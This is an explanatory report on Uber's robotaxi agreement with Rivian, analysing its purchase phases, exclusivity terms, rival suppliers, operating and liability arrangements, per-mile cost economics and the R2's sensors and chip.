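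The actual price could well be higher. A robotaxi needs equipment that the cheapest R2 may lack, and the contract mentions a separate price for that equipment and an extended warranty. Every extra $10,000 per car would add $100 million to Phase 1 and $400 million to Phase 2.

Other factors point to a lower price. Fleet buyers usually get discounts, and Rivian could afford to sell the car cheaply because it will also collect recurring fees for the driving software. The estimate excludes those fees. Tax credits could lower the real cost to whichever company keeps them, but Rivian redacted which company that is.

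### If Rivian is two years late

If Rivian doesn't have a working robotaxi until 2030 instead of 2028, Uber would probably not have to buy any Phase 1 cars in the meantime, since the hidden conditions almost certainly include some proof that the car can drive itself. Rivian would be less protected, because it or its suppliers must pay for the tools to build the robotaxi, and nothing in the visible text obliges Uber to contribute if the cars come late.

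The convertible R2s may be an exception. They only have to be capable of Level 4, so Rivian might meet the condition for them well before the robotaxi is ready. Uber could then own R2s that still need a human driver while it waits for the software.

A delay would also leave less time for purchases, because the ten-year contract ends in March 2036. Starting in early 2028 would leave about eight years, and starting in early 2030 would leave about six. The companies could extend the contract only if both agreed.

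Rivian may stop making the R2, and the robotaxi with it, before then if it gives Uber notice. If Uber asked, Rivian would have to negotiate in good faith to keep the robotaxi in production. A redacted provision covers what happens if Rivian cannot do so and Uber still has cars to buy under its guarantee.

### If the companies cannot agree on a price

Suppose the cars work well and Uber has bought its 10,000. Rivian wants $60,000 for each Phase 2 car and Uber offers $45,000 (both figures are invented), a difference of $600 million over 40,000 cars. If they don't agree on a price before the deadline, the nullification event occurs and Uber's duty to buy the 40,000 presumably ends.

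An arbitrator probably could not save the Phase 2 sale by choosing a price between the two sides' figures. California law, which governs the contract, sets a reasonable price when a buyer and seller of goods fail to agree on one, unless they did not intend to be bound without an agreed price. The clause that nullifies Phase 2 if the price is missing is good evidence that Uber and Rivian did not intend to be bound without one.

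Either company can therefore prevent Phase 2 by refusing to agree to terms, as long as it does not negotiate in bad faith. Uber can refuse more easily if it can get robotaxis from other suppliers by then, whereas Rivian may have prepared to build tens of thousands of cars for one customer. But if the first 10,000 cars are profitable, Uber will want more of them too. The companies could also make a new deal after the deadline, so a nullification event would not necessarily end Uber's purchases.

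### If Uber wants fewer cars

Phase 1 would be tested more severely if Rivian met every condition and could deliver, but Uber had fewer passengers than it had hoped and wanted only 6,000 of the 10,000 cars. The visible text gives Uber no general right to reduce the number. The rescheduling clause covers problems on Rivian's side, and weak demand is not among the emergencies, such as wars and epidemics, that excuse a failure to perform.

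Uber would first check the seven exceptions, one of which may cover this situation. If none does, it could ask a fleet partner to take the other 4,000 cars or ask Rivian for more time.

Uber could also refuse to buy the cars and face a claim for damages. At $45,000 each, the 4,000 cars would cost $180 million, but Rivian could not normally claim the full price of cars it could sell elsewhere. If it sold them as ordinary R2s for $5,000 less each than Uber would have paid, it would lose about $20 million, plus some costs. Cars full of specialised equipment might be much harder to sell, which would increase the damages. The contract also limits what either side can claim, but Rivian redacted those terms.

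If Uber did not fix the breach, Rivian could end the framework agreement, but it would then lose its main robotaxi customer and probably any remaining investment payments. Rivian would have good reason to accept a slower schedule instead, and Uber would know that when it asked for one.

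## What exclusivity means in the agreement

When Rivian and Uber announced the deal, they described the robotaxis as "available exclusively through the Uber platform". They were referring to the fleet that Uber or its fleet partners will own. An owner can choose which app its cars appear on, so the phrase is little evidence of what Rivian gave up.

Rivian's concessions are in section 3.10 of the Master Framework Agreement, in which Rivian made Uber three separate promises:

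- **Sales ban:** Rivian may not sell Level 4 cars to Uber's direct competitors during an exclusivity period.
- **Right of first launch:** Uber may launch Rivian robotaxis in each new market before Rivian launches them there with a direct competitor.
- **Early access:** once the two companies decide to launch in a market, Uber gets a head start there.

Rivian redacted how long each promise lasts.

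### The sales ban

The ban on sales to Uber's competitors began on 18 March 2026, long before Rivian had a Level 4 car to sell. It covers robotaxis and any other R2 with Rivian's Level 4 system. Rivian must also keep its affiliates from selling these cars to Uber's competitors and may not authorise anyone else to do so.

If the exclusivity period is a fixed number of years from signing, any delay at Rivian shortens Uber's advantage. For example, a hypothetical five-year period would end in March 2031. Uber would have about three years of exclusivity after the cars arrived if they came in early 2028, but only about one if they came in early 2030. If the period instead ends a set time after the first launch, a delay would not shorten Uber's advantage.

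A direct competitor is a company, or a subsidiary of one, that is "primarily engaged in the business of" something that Rivian redacted. A second, alternative test is entirely blank and may be a list of names. Lyft, Uber's main ride-hailing rival in the United States, almost certainly qualifies. Waymo's status is less clear because it runs its own ride service and also supplies Uber. Amazon, Rivian's largest van customer, owns the robotaxi company Zoox, but taxi rides are not Amazon's main business. Mathews describes the competitors as ride-hailing rivals, but the contract also covers restaurant and grocery deliveries, so a delivery company such as DoorDash might count too.

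The visible wording of the ban has several gaps:

- Rivian may not "intentionally" sell to a competitor. If Lyft bought used Level 4 R2s from a rental company, Rivian would probably not have broken its promise.
- The ban covers the R2, and other models only if both companies agree in writing. Read literally, it would let Rivian sell Lyft a Level 4 version of its larger SUV, the R1S.
- The ban applies to cars. Nothing visible would stop Rivian from licensing its driving software to another carmaker that supplies Lyft.

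Redacted text elsewhere may close some of these gaps, but six redacted exclusions could weaken the ban further. These exclusions apply to all three promises and to Uber's best-price clause.

If Rivian agreed to sell 500 robotaxis to Lyft, Uber could ask a court to block the sale while an arbitrator considered the dispute. Uber could also end the contract if Rivian failed to cure the breach within 90 days, but a court order would be much more useful because ending the contract would probably end Uber's exclusivity altogether.

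### First launch and early access

The right of first launch applies to markets that Rivian's robotaxis have not yet entered. Early access applies once Uber and Rivian decide to launch in a particular market. Rivian says in its summary for investors that Uber then has a specified period before Rivian may sell Level 4 cars to a direct competitor, or launch with a direct competitor, in that market.

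The contract's definition of a market is redacted too. If a market is a city, a launch in San Francisco would give Uber a head start only there, but if it is a state, the head start would extend to Los Angeles. The contract also uses the term "Qualified Market", which has no visible definition. The term may refer to a market that meets conditions for launching, such as having the necessary permits.

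The promises could overlap, as an example with invented dates shows. Suppose the sales ban ends in March 2031, a market is a city, and early access lasts 12 months from launch. Uber launches in Seattle in January 2031. From March, Rivian could sell robotaxis to Lyft for some cities, but not for Seattle until January 2032. In Denver, where Uber has not launched, Rivian would first have to offer Uber the chance to launch, provided the right of first launch (ROFL) was still in force. A redacted "Market ROFL Period" probably limits how long Uber could delay a launch in Denver.

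The two launch rights add little while the sales ban lasts, because Rivian cannot sell Level 4 R2s to a competitor anywhere. They would matter if Rivian kept its cars and offered rides through Lyft, since that would not be a sale. The rights would be most valuable after the ban ends, which suggests that the companies expect the ban to end well before the ten-year contract does.

### A Level 4 car for a private owner

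Rivian may sell a Level 4 R2 to a private owner, because the sales ban covers only direct competitors and no plausible definition of that term includes a family buying a car. The contract defines "Consumer", but Rivian redacted the definition and every passage that uses the term. One of the six exclusions may expressly protect sales to consumers.

The case is harder if the owner wants the car to earn money on Lyft's app during working hours. Lyft has not bought the car, and the owner never signed Uber's contract. The right of first launch probably doesn't apply either, because it covers only cars with robotaxi equipment.

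The car would need software to receive trips from Lyft, so Rivian would probably have to cooperate. The contract's introduction describes Rivian's plan to develop such software for ride-hailing and delivery networks generally, potentially including cars that other people own. The companies therefore foresaw Rivians operating on other networks, but the visible text does not settle whether Rivian may connect privately owned cars to Lyft while Uber's exclusivity lasts.

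### A ride service run by Rivian

The contract uses the term "Company Proprietary Service" for a ride or delivery network that Rivian might operate itself. The definition excludes a service run in partnership with one of Uber's direct competitors. The rest of the definition is redacted, as is almost all of section 2.5, which contains the rules for Rivian's own service.

The visible exclusivity promises would not stop Rivian from launching its own app, because Rivian would not be selling cars to an Uber competitor or launching with one. Section 2.5 could still, for example, impose a waiting period or require Rivian to offer Uber the same cars.

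One clue suggests that the hidden rules restrict Rivian. Four of the six exclusions can suspend part of section 2.5 along with Uber's exclusivity, its best-price clause and its right to buy robotaxis. The other three terms benefit Uber, so this part of section 2.5 probably does too. The evidence is thin, though, and the public text does not establish whether Rivian may compete with Uber in this way.

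### If a rival buys Rivian

If Lyft took over Rivian, Uber could end the framework agreement and stop its remaining investment payments. Under the contract, a takeover counts as a transfer of the contract to the new owner, and Rivian may not transfer it to a direct competitor of Uber. If it did, Uber could terminate immediately, without the 90-day wait. Rivian's summary also lists a takeover by a direct competitor as grounds for termination, though the matching clause is probably redacted.

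Terminating the agreement would not keep the cars away from Lyft. By leaving, Uber would probably free Rivian's new owner from the sales ban, and Lyft would then control the factory and the driving software. Uber might do better to stay and try to enforce its exclusivity, at least until it had another source of cars.

A buyer of Rivian that does not compete with Uber, such as another carmaker, could generally take over the contract, including the exclusivity promises, without Uber's consent. One of the redacted termination rights limits this freedom in some way. Amazon already holds about 11 per cent of Rivian's shares and owns Zoox. The public text does not settle whether it could take over the contract in the same way, because the definition of a direct competitor is missing.

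Control normally means at least half of the voting rights, but a smaller holding can count if it carries the power to direct management. A rival could therefore buy a few per cent of Rivian on the stock market without giving Uber grounds to withdraw.

### When the ten years end

The initial term ends on 18 March 2036. The contract provides that it "will automatically renew" for a year at a time, but only if both companies agree in writing beforehand.

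Uber could keep running the Rivians it had already bought. The provisions it needs for this remain in force as long as the cars are active on its app. The fee schedule also remains in force for that time, so Uber would keep paying Rivian for the driving software.

Section 3.10 is not among the visible provisions that remain in force after the contract ends, although the list has gaps. Rivian could therefore almost certainly sell robotaxis to Lyft once the contract ended, even if the exclusivity period had not expired by then. The same would probably apply if either company ended the contract early.

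### What Uber remains free to do

Section 2.3 leaves both companies free to work with anyone, except as section 3.10 provides, and Rivian makes all the unredacted promises in section 3.10. Uber can list Waymo's cars, buy Lucids and invest in other carmakers. Another clause leaves Uber free to develop its own driving system. Section 2.3 ends with a redacted exception, which might restrict Uber, Rivian or both.

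Uber promised to give Rivian's robotaxis network infrastructure and customer support at least as good as it gives any other partner's. The visible text of the agreement does not extend that promise to how Uber assigns rides, so if a Lucid and a Rivian were waiting on the same street, Uber could send the Lucid.

Under an earlier deal, Waymo's cars were available in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber. In July 2026, Waymo notified Uber that it would launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, as Popa reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). An Uber spokesperson said the change would also free Uber to add other suppliers there, which implies that exclusivity had restricted both companies. In the Rivian deal, Uber offers an investment and a conditional promise to buy cars, but does not appear to commit to exclusivity.

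### Uber's other robotaxi deals

| Supplier | Uber's investment | Cars | Launch on Uber | State at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian | $300 million paid; up to $950 million more | 10,000 if Rivian meets the conditions; 40,000 or more if they agree on a price | 2028 | Level 4 system in development |
| Lucid and Nuro | About $500 million each, with part of Nuro's conditional | At least 20,000, subject to conditions | First quarter of 2027, previously 2026 | Tests with nobody at the wheel |
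| Waymo | Uber lists Waymo's cars | Not stated | Phoenix in 2023; Austin and Atlanta already running | Gone from Uber in Phoenix; exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta ends in January 2028 |
| Zoox | Uber lists Zoox's cars | Not stated | Las Vegas in 2026; Los Angeles planned for 2027 | On Uber's app |
| Motional | Uber lists Motional's cars | Not stated | Las Vegas in 2026 | Driverless rides for Uber passengers |
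| Wayve and Nissan | Not stated | Not stated | Tokyo, planned for late 2026 | Last reported as a plan, in March |
| Nvidia and Stellantis | Not stated | Not stated | Planned from 2027, reaching 28 cities by 2028 | Last reported as a plan, in March |

Uber's deal with Lucid and Nuro, for a version of Lucid's electric SUV, the Gravity, most resembles its deal with Rivian. Mathews described the purchase as "up to" 20,000 cars, but Lucid reported a minimum of 20,000 over six years from the start of production. Uber's commitment depends on Lucid's volumes, quality and timeliness, and on Lucid continuing to make the ordinary Gravity.

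Uber initially invested $300 million in Lucid and could not sell the shares it bought for 18 months. This makes it more plausible that the redacted last section of Rivian's Subscription Agreement contains a similar restriction, though that is still a guess.

By June 2026, Uber had raised its commitment to Lucid to $500 million and had reportedly committed about as much to Nuro, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*. Uber is paying Nuro in stages, as it is with Rivian. Nuro's next targets were reportedly to test cars without a safety driver, begin carrying passengers and expand the service in 2027. Rivian's secret milestones may be similar, since Uber negotiated both deals.

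Nuro has started on the first of those targets. In November, Uber began testing the Lucids without a safety driver in four cities south of San Francisco, after almost a year of tests with one on board. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) also reports that the public launch has slipped from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. The Lucids should still reach Uber's passengers about a year before the first Rivians.

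Waymo, by contrast, is relying less on Uber. Its cars left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot, as Popa reported in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (2026). In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars may stay on Uber's app after exclusivity ends, but passengers will have less reason to use Uber to find one. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the present arrangement a "crapshoot" for riders, who aren't guaranteed a Waymo when they order an Uber.

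In late 2026, Uber added cars from another supplier, Zoox, for the first time, as Singh reported in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (2026). According to Broderick's *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026), Hyundai's Motional was also carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with no human driver by 2 December.

The Next Web's March survey of Uber's deals describes the plans for Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Uber also offers robotaxis from the Chinese company WeRide in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, according to S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026).

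### Spreading the risk

Khosrowshahi is betting that Uber can lead the robotaxi business without building the best driverless car itself. Singh says he wants developers to compete over the car while Uber controls booking, payment and the relationship with the passenger. The Next Web and Carscoops see the Rivian deal as part of Uber's effort to avoid relying on a single supplier. S&P Global says Uber leaves most of the development cost and risk to its partners, and now invests in some of them to secure a supply of cars.

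Events since March support this strategy. Waymo has left Uber in one city and will end its exclusivity in two more, and the Lucid launch is late. But Uber has gained driverless cars from Zoox and Motional. Uber's shares fell more than 4 per cent on the news about Austin and Atlanta, so investors evidently still care about Waymo. Popa also reports that Uber had complained about the safety and reliability of Waymo's cars, so Uber had its own reasons to want alternatives.

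Uber's own investments may have added to the tension. In March, Mathews asked whether Waymo would start to see Uber as a rival once Uber owned robotaxis. Waymo gave notice four months later. Mawakana cited riders' experience as the reason, and there is no public evidence that the Rivian deal influenced the decision.

The disadvantage for Rivian is that Uber depends less on its success. This is an inference from the terms, and neither Mathews nor The Next Web makes it. Mawakana comes closest, but she complained about how a mixed fleet affects Waymo's riders, not about how much Uber needs Rivian's cars.

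Uber's interests are divided. It has paid Rivian $300 million and has committed about $1 billion to Lucid and Nuro together. Rivian would become the larger investment only if it met nearly all of its milestones. If Rivian fell behind, Uber could put more effort into the Lucid vehicles, but Rivian still could not sell Level 4 R2s to Lyft until the exclusivity period ended.

Uber may also have trouble finding enough passengers for all its partners' cars. In November it announced more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Its minimum purchase from Lucid and the first phase from Rivian total 30,000 cars, about 15 times as many. Uber must buy the first 10,000 Rivians if certain conditions are met, which gives it a reason to give them passengers, but the visible contract does not guarantee those cars any trips.

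San Francisco could be an early test. If both launches go to plan, Uber will have run Lucids in the Bay Area for about a year when the first Rivians arrive. Uber would then know what a Lucid earns there, and Rivian would have to show that its car was worth adding.

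## Who owns, operates and earns from the cars

Under its deal with Uber, Rivian builds the cars and develops the driving system. Uber or a fleet partner owns the cars, and Uber sells the rides.

| Service | Builds the car | Develops the driving system | Owns the fleet | Sells the ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivians on Uber | Rivian | Rivian | Uber or a fleet partner | Uber |
| Lucids on Uber | Lucid | Nuro | Uber or a fleet partner | Uber |
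| Waymos on Uber in Austin | Other carmakers | Waymo | Waymo | Uber |
| Waymos in Phoenix | Other carmakers | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |

When a Waymo car in Austin sits idle, Waymo has money tied up in it, while Uber loses only its share of the fares. An idle Rivian would cost Uber or its fleet partner money, whichever bought the car. Rivian will already have been paid for the car, and its later income from it will depend mostly on software fees.

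A fleet partner may own the cars, look after them or do both. It could be an investment fund that only owns the cars, or a taxi company that washes and charges cars owned by others. In Tokyo, Uber has hired the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu to run the depots and charging for its robotaxi pilot, as Holloway reported in *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet* (2026).

### Who runs the cars

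Rivian's Master Framework Agreement defines two kinds of worker who may monitor or operate a car while it is moving. An in-car operator may work for either company or for a contractor. A remote operator works from outside the car, and the definition covers only Uber and its contractors. Uber therefore seems set to provide the remote operators, although Rivian knows the driving system better. The definition does not require Uber to provide them, and Rivian redacted the whole section on how the companies relate to these workers.

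Once a Level 4 car has stopped safely, a remote operator may still advise it on how to get around an obstacle such as a burst water main. The contract's definition is broad enough to include driving the car remotely, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies plan to do that.

Rivian will handle some operating duties at first and later hand them to Uber. The companies still have to agree on the dates, within set limits. Rivian redacted both the duties and those limits. The latest permitted date depends on the "achievement" of something, apparently a milestone. This may mean that Rivian looks after the early cars while it proves the system, and Uber takes over once the work is routine. The contract mentions fleet partners both before and after the handover, so Rivian could also hire one at first.

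The timing of the handover affects costs, because each company pays for its own duties unless they agree otherwise. If the handover includes the depots, Rivian would stop paying for them sooner if it happened early. The split can also vary by city, because a local deployment plan overrides the framework agreement where the two conflict.

### How Rivian gets paid

Uber alone sets passenger fares. If it cut fares in San Francisco to compete with Waymo, Rivian would have no right to object under the publicly disclosed terms.

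Rivian earns money from selling the cars, from a "recurring automated driver" (RAD) fee for the Level 4 software and its updates, and from parts and service. Uber or the fleet partner owes the RAD fee for the life of each car, so a fund that bought 1,000 Rivians would also take on continuing payments to Rivian. A separate Aftermarket Services Agreement is to cover warranty work, spare parts and support, but Rivian has not published its terms. If Uber wants help beyond what the contracts include, Rivian can wait to provide it until they agree on a price.

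Rivian redacted the amount of the RAD fee and how the companies calculate it. If the fee were 20 cents per mile (an invented figure) and a car drove 70,000 miles a year, Rivian would earn $14,000 a year from that car. Over five years, that would be $70,000, more than the $45,000 price of the cheapest R2.

A per-mile fee would make Rivian share the risk of weak demand, since it would earn nothing from an idle car. With a flat annual fee, the owner would pay even while the car was parked. The contract also mentions a possible "Fare Addendum", so in some cities Rivian's pay may depend partly on fares.

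The published fee schedule covers cars bought before and during Phase 1, so the Phase 2 price negotiations will probably have to settle the software fee as well. At the hypothetical fee of $14,000 per car per year, 40,000 cars would bring Rivian $560 million a year, so the fee could matter more than a few thousand dollars on the price of each car.

### Who controls the data

The data-sharing section is blank, but a clause on security breaches hints at who owns the data. Uber has to warn Rivian if an outsider gains access to a car's basic data or sensor data, and Rivian has to warn Uber about breaches involving data on the car's occupants, Uber's trips or Uber's platform. A company usually warns the party whose data has leaked, which suggests that the sensor data is Rivian's and the passenger data is Uber's. Video from inside the cabin might therefore belong to Uber, even though Rivian built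 the car.

Neither company may give the other personal data unless a deployment plan provides for it. Between the two companies, the one that shares such data still owns it. Another clause bars Rivian from using something, but Rivian redacted what it is. The public text therefore does not show whether Rivian may train its software on recordings from Uber's fleet.

### Who pays after a crash

A cyclist hit by a driverless Rivian is not bound by the contract and could sue either company or both. The contract affects only how the companies divide the costs. Each promises to indemnify the other, meaning to cover its losses, against outside claims that result from certain causes, which Rivian redacted. A crash could fall under both promises, for example if the software braked late and a fleet partner had neglected the brakes. The contract has a procedure for such claims, but Rivian also redacted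 the rule for dividing them.

The warranties help with the simpler cases. Rivian guarantees that each car is in working condition and meets its specifications on delivery. Uber must keep the cars in its service compliant with the legal requirements for operation. Rivian would therefore probably be responsible for a faulty weld, and Uber or its fleet partner for bald tyres. It is much harder to say who would pay for a bad decision by the software two years after delivery.

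Both companies must carry insurance in every deployment and show proof of it before the cars go on the app. Each pays for its own policies, and the policy limits do not cap what either company may owe the other. Rivian redacted nearly everything about what the policies cover.

A single cap appears to limit what the companies can claim from each other across all their vehicle contracts. It does not apply to fraud, or to a redacted type of breach by Rivian that would seriously harm Uber. The unredacted text has no equivalent exception for harm that Uber does to Rivian.

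### One car's day

Uber uses its existing fleet partners for robotaxi depots, cleaning, charging and repairs, according to Fintool, a financial research site. No Rivian robotaxi is in service yet, so the day described below is hypothetical.

The car leaves its depot at six in the morning with a full battery and drives two miles to its first passenger. By midnight it has completed 28 trips averaging five miles, or 140 miles with passengers. It has driven another 60 miles empty to reach pickups, move to busier streets and return to the depot.

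During the afternoon, a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car stops safely, and a remote operator checks the cameras and approves a way around. Later a passenger spills a drink and the car has to return for cleaning, so the owner pays for the empty miles and loses an hour of fares. At night the fleet partner's staff charge the car, wipe its sensors and replace a worn tyre. If a sensor has failed, Rivian supplies the part, and the car may miss the next morning's busiest hours while it waits.

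The figure of 28 trips is based on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), where Khosrowshahi said that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber's app were often in the mid-20s to low 30s.

### What a mile costs

The owner pays for every mile, but passengers pay only for the miles they ride. The useful figure is therefore the cost per paid mile:

cost per paid mile = (price ÷ years of life + yearly costs) ÷ paid miles a year + running cost per mile ÷ (1 − share of empty miles)

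The first part divides the fixed costs by the paid miles. The second part adds the cost of electricity, tyres and repairs, including those for the empty miles. Only two inputs in this example come from Uber.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $75,000 | Middle of the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid |
| Trips a day | 28 | Within Khosrowshahi's range |
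| Miles a trip | 5 | Assumption |
| Days in service a year | 350 | Assumption |
| Share of empty miles | 30% | Assumption |
| Useful life | 5 years, with no resale value | Assumption |
| Depot and cleaning | $12,000 a year | Assumption |
| Remote help | $12,600 a year | Assumption: one worker at $40 an hour for every 20 cars, 18 hours a day |
| Insurance | $10,000 a year | Assumption |
| Electricity, tyres and repairs | $0.20 per mile driven | Assumption |

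The car covers 49,000 paid miles a year and 70,000 miles in all. Its price comes to $15,000 a year and the other fixed costs to $34,600:

($15,000 + $34,600) ÷ 49,000 + $0.20 ÷ 0.70 = $1.01 + $0.29 = $1.30

A five-mile trip therefore costs the owner about $6.50. This figure excludes interest, Rivian's software fee and Uber's own costs, such as customer support. The next table varies one input at a time, and the ranges are also assumptions.

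| Input | Better case | Cost per paid mile | Worse case | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips a day | 32 | $1.17 | 14 | $2.31 |
| Cars per remote worker | 40 | $1.17 | 5 | $2.07 |
| Useful life | 7 years | $1.21 | 3 years | $1.50 |
| Depot and cleaning, per year | $8,000 | $1.22 | $20,000 | $1.46 |
| Share of empty miles | 20% | $1.26 | 45% | $1.38 |
| Price of the car | $45,000 | $1.18 | $90,000 | $1.36 |

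The number of trips and the number of cars per remote worker affect the cost per mile most. A car at the R2's lowest retail price would save only 12 cents a mile, while halving the trips would add just over a dollar. This ranking depends partly on the range assumed for each input. If each cost doubled, the car's price would matter slightly more than remote help, but it is much more likely that a remote worker can handle only a few cars in the first year than that the car's price doubles.

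The table probably understates the effect of empty miles, because it keeps the number of trips fixed. A car that drives farther to each pickup has less time to carry passengers.

### Why Uber might want to own the cars

The strongest reason for Uber to own robotaxis is that other companies may stop supplying them. Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026) quotes the strategist Grayson Brulte, who warns that Uber could be cut out if Waymo and Tesla run their own networks. Waymo has since moved in that direction. If Uber owns its Rivians, no supplier can move them to a rival app. S&P Global adds that Uber can influence the design of the cars it orders and so offer passengers a more consistent ride.

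Uber could also earn more from each fare by owning the car. Assuming a $12 fare for a five-mile ride and a 20 per cent commission (both invented figures), Uber would keep $2.40 if somebody else owned the car. If Uber owned it, the company would collect the full $12 and pay $6.50 in vehicle costs and about $1.43 in software fees, at an invented rate of 20 cents per mile driven, leaving $4.07.

This advantage disappears quickly if the cars are less busy. On the same assumptions, owning a car earns more than taking a commission only above about 21 trips a day, and it loses money below about 16. At 14 trips a day, Uber would lose 98 cents on each ride, whereas a marketplace would still earn $2.40.

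Khosrowshahi's figures are well above both thresholds, but they come from small fleets. Uber expected to have only 700 autonomous cars on its app by the end of 2026, according to *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research company Morningstar (Szumski, 2026). Thousands of cars would probably average fewer trips each, because they would also have to take the inconvenient trips that a few dozen cars in a busy city can leave out.

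Demand also varies by day and hour. If Uber bought enough robotaxis for Friday night, many would stand idle on Tuesday morning. Human drivers can go home when business is slow, and they bear the cost of their own cars. Uber could therefore buy only enough robotaxis for ordinary demand and rely on drivers at peak times. This is an advantage over Waymo, which has no drivers to call on in the cities where it works alone.

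Buying 10,000 cars at $75,000 each would also tie up $750 million. If the owner borrowed at 8 per cent and repaid the loan steadily over five years, interest would average about $3,000 per car a year, or 6 cents per paid mile. Obsolescence is a bigger risk. If better sensors made the cars outdated after three years instead of five, the cost would rise by 20 cents per paid mile. The owner probably couldn't switch to another company's driving software, so it would depend on Rivian for as long as it kept the cars.

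### How Uber plans to pay for them

Uber's executives describe owning the cars as a way to get the business started. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*, its finance chief at the time said in November 2025 that Uber would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish the fleets' economics, meaning it would risk its own money first to show others what the cars could earn.

His successor, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on Uber's August 2026 call that the company plans to invest $10 billion in autonomous vehicles over several years. Part of this buys shares in companies that develop driving systems, usually with milestones, as in the Rivian deal. The rest supports fleet operations, property and commitments to carmakers. He mentioned commitments for about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years but did not break the number down, so it is unclear whether it includes the 40,000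 Rivians of Phase 2.

Uber probably cannot buy all these cars within the $10 billion. At $75,000 each, the price of the Lucid, they would cost $9 billion, and Uber has already announced investments of up to $2.25 billion in Rivian, Lucid and Nuro. At $45,000 each, the cars would cost $5.4 billion, which would fit the budget but leave little more than $2 billion after those investments for depots, property and other partners.

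Uber has the money to start. It generated just over $10 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capital spending) in the 12 months to June 2026, though it aims to spend about half of its free cash flow on share buybacks. Krishnamurthy said Uber was working with outside financial sponsors so that it would not have to fund the larger fleets entirely from its own balance sheet. He did not name any sponsors or say when they might take over cars.

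Szumski prefers partnerships in which Uber owns few assets, but he thinks Waymo's independent launches make it more likely that Uber will have to finance cars itself. He also warns that a shortage of human drivers abroad could force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like, reducing its profit per ride.

Outside investors would face the same uncertainty about how busy the cars will be. A fund would want to see what Rivians earn in a large fleet before buying thousands of them, but Uber cannot provide those figures until someone has bought such a fleet. A cautious fund might also ask Uber to guarantee a minimum income per car, in which case Uber would still lose money when the cars stood idle, even though it no longer owned them.

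## The R2's sensors, computer and robotaxi equipment

Rivian's robotaxi will use the company's Gen 3 self-driving hardware, which consists of 17 sensors and a computer with two Rivian-designed chips. Rivian presented it in December 2025 at its first Autonomy & AI Day, in Palo Alto. Most of the technical detail comes from Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a machine transcript of that event.

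| Sensor | Number | What it measures | Where it is weak | What covers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 11, with 65 megapixels in total | Colour, shape and fine detail | Darkness, glare and fog; distance is only an estimate | Radar and lidar |
| Radar | 5: one at the front, four at the corners | Distance and speed, by radio echo | Fine detail; cannot read signs or signals | Cameras and lidar |
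| Lidar | 1, facing forward | Distance to millions of points, by laser light | Fog and heavy rain; no colour; no view behind | Radar in bad weather, cameras for colour, both for the rear |

Cameras supply most of the data and are the only sensors that can distinguish a red light from a green one. But a camera records a flat image, so the software has to estimate distances. Vidya Rajagopalan, Rivian's head of electrical hardware, acknowledged that these estimates are much less accurate than a lidar's measurements.

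Radar works in total darkness, and its radio waves pass through fog that blocks light. The four corner radars also have a short-range mode precise enough for Rivian to leave out the ultrasonic sensors that many cars use for parking.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well at night. Rajagopalan said that a modern car lidar takes about five million measurements a second, 25 times as many as ten years earlier. The R2 has only one lidar, at the top of the windscreen. The car would have to rely on its cameras and corner radars to detect a cyclist coming up from behind on a dark street.

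Rivian presented lidar as part of its answer to fog, which slightly overstates how well lidar works in those conditions. Fog scatters a laser beam much as it scatters headlights, so radar would probably help more.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose an R2 is travelling at 30 mph along an unlit street, and a pedestrian in dark clothes is about to step out from behind a parked van.

No sensor can see through the van. The lidar may detect the pedestrian's feet under the van, and radar sometimes picks up an echo that has bounced along the road. James Philbin, who leads Rivian's work on autonomy, said radar helps the system detect more hidden objects. Neither effect is reliable, so the car should slow down before it reaches the van.

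When the pedestrian's shoulder appears, the cameras may record only a few dark pixels against a dark background. The lidar measures a cluster of points where there was open road a moment earlier. Radar also receives an echo, but it measures speed only towards or away from the car, so someone walking straight across the road can look much like a lamp post. Over several sweeps, the lidar shows the sideways movement. Once the headlights reach the pedestrian, the cameras can show that this is a person and which way they are facing.

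Earlier detection can prevent the crash. Say the pedestrian appears 22 metres ahead and the car brakes after 0.3 seconds, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. It stops in about 17 metres. If the software needs another half-second to be sure of what the cameras show, the car travels almost 7 metres farther before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at about 10 mph. (The reaction times are invented.)

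### The RAP1 chip

RAP1 replaces the Nvidia chips in Rivian's earlier self-driving computer, according to The Drive. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes it with a "5-nanometre" process, a name for a manufacturing generation rather than the size of any part. Designing a chip is slow and expensive, but Rivian expected its own chip to save money per car and suit the task better than a general-purpose one. Rajagopalan also said that Rivian could start on the software almost a year earlier than with a supplier's chip (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

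Most of the computing power is in the chip's neural engine, which runs a compact version of the Large Driving Model, the neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. RAP1 also has 14 general-purpose processor cores and eight cores for tasks with strict deadlines. The British company Arm designed these cores. Arm executive Henry says in *Rivian's autonomy breakthrough built with Arm* that some of them are only for safety functions.

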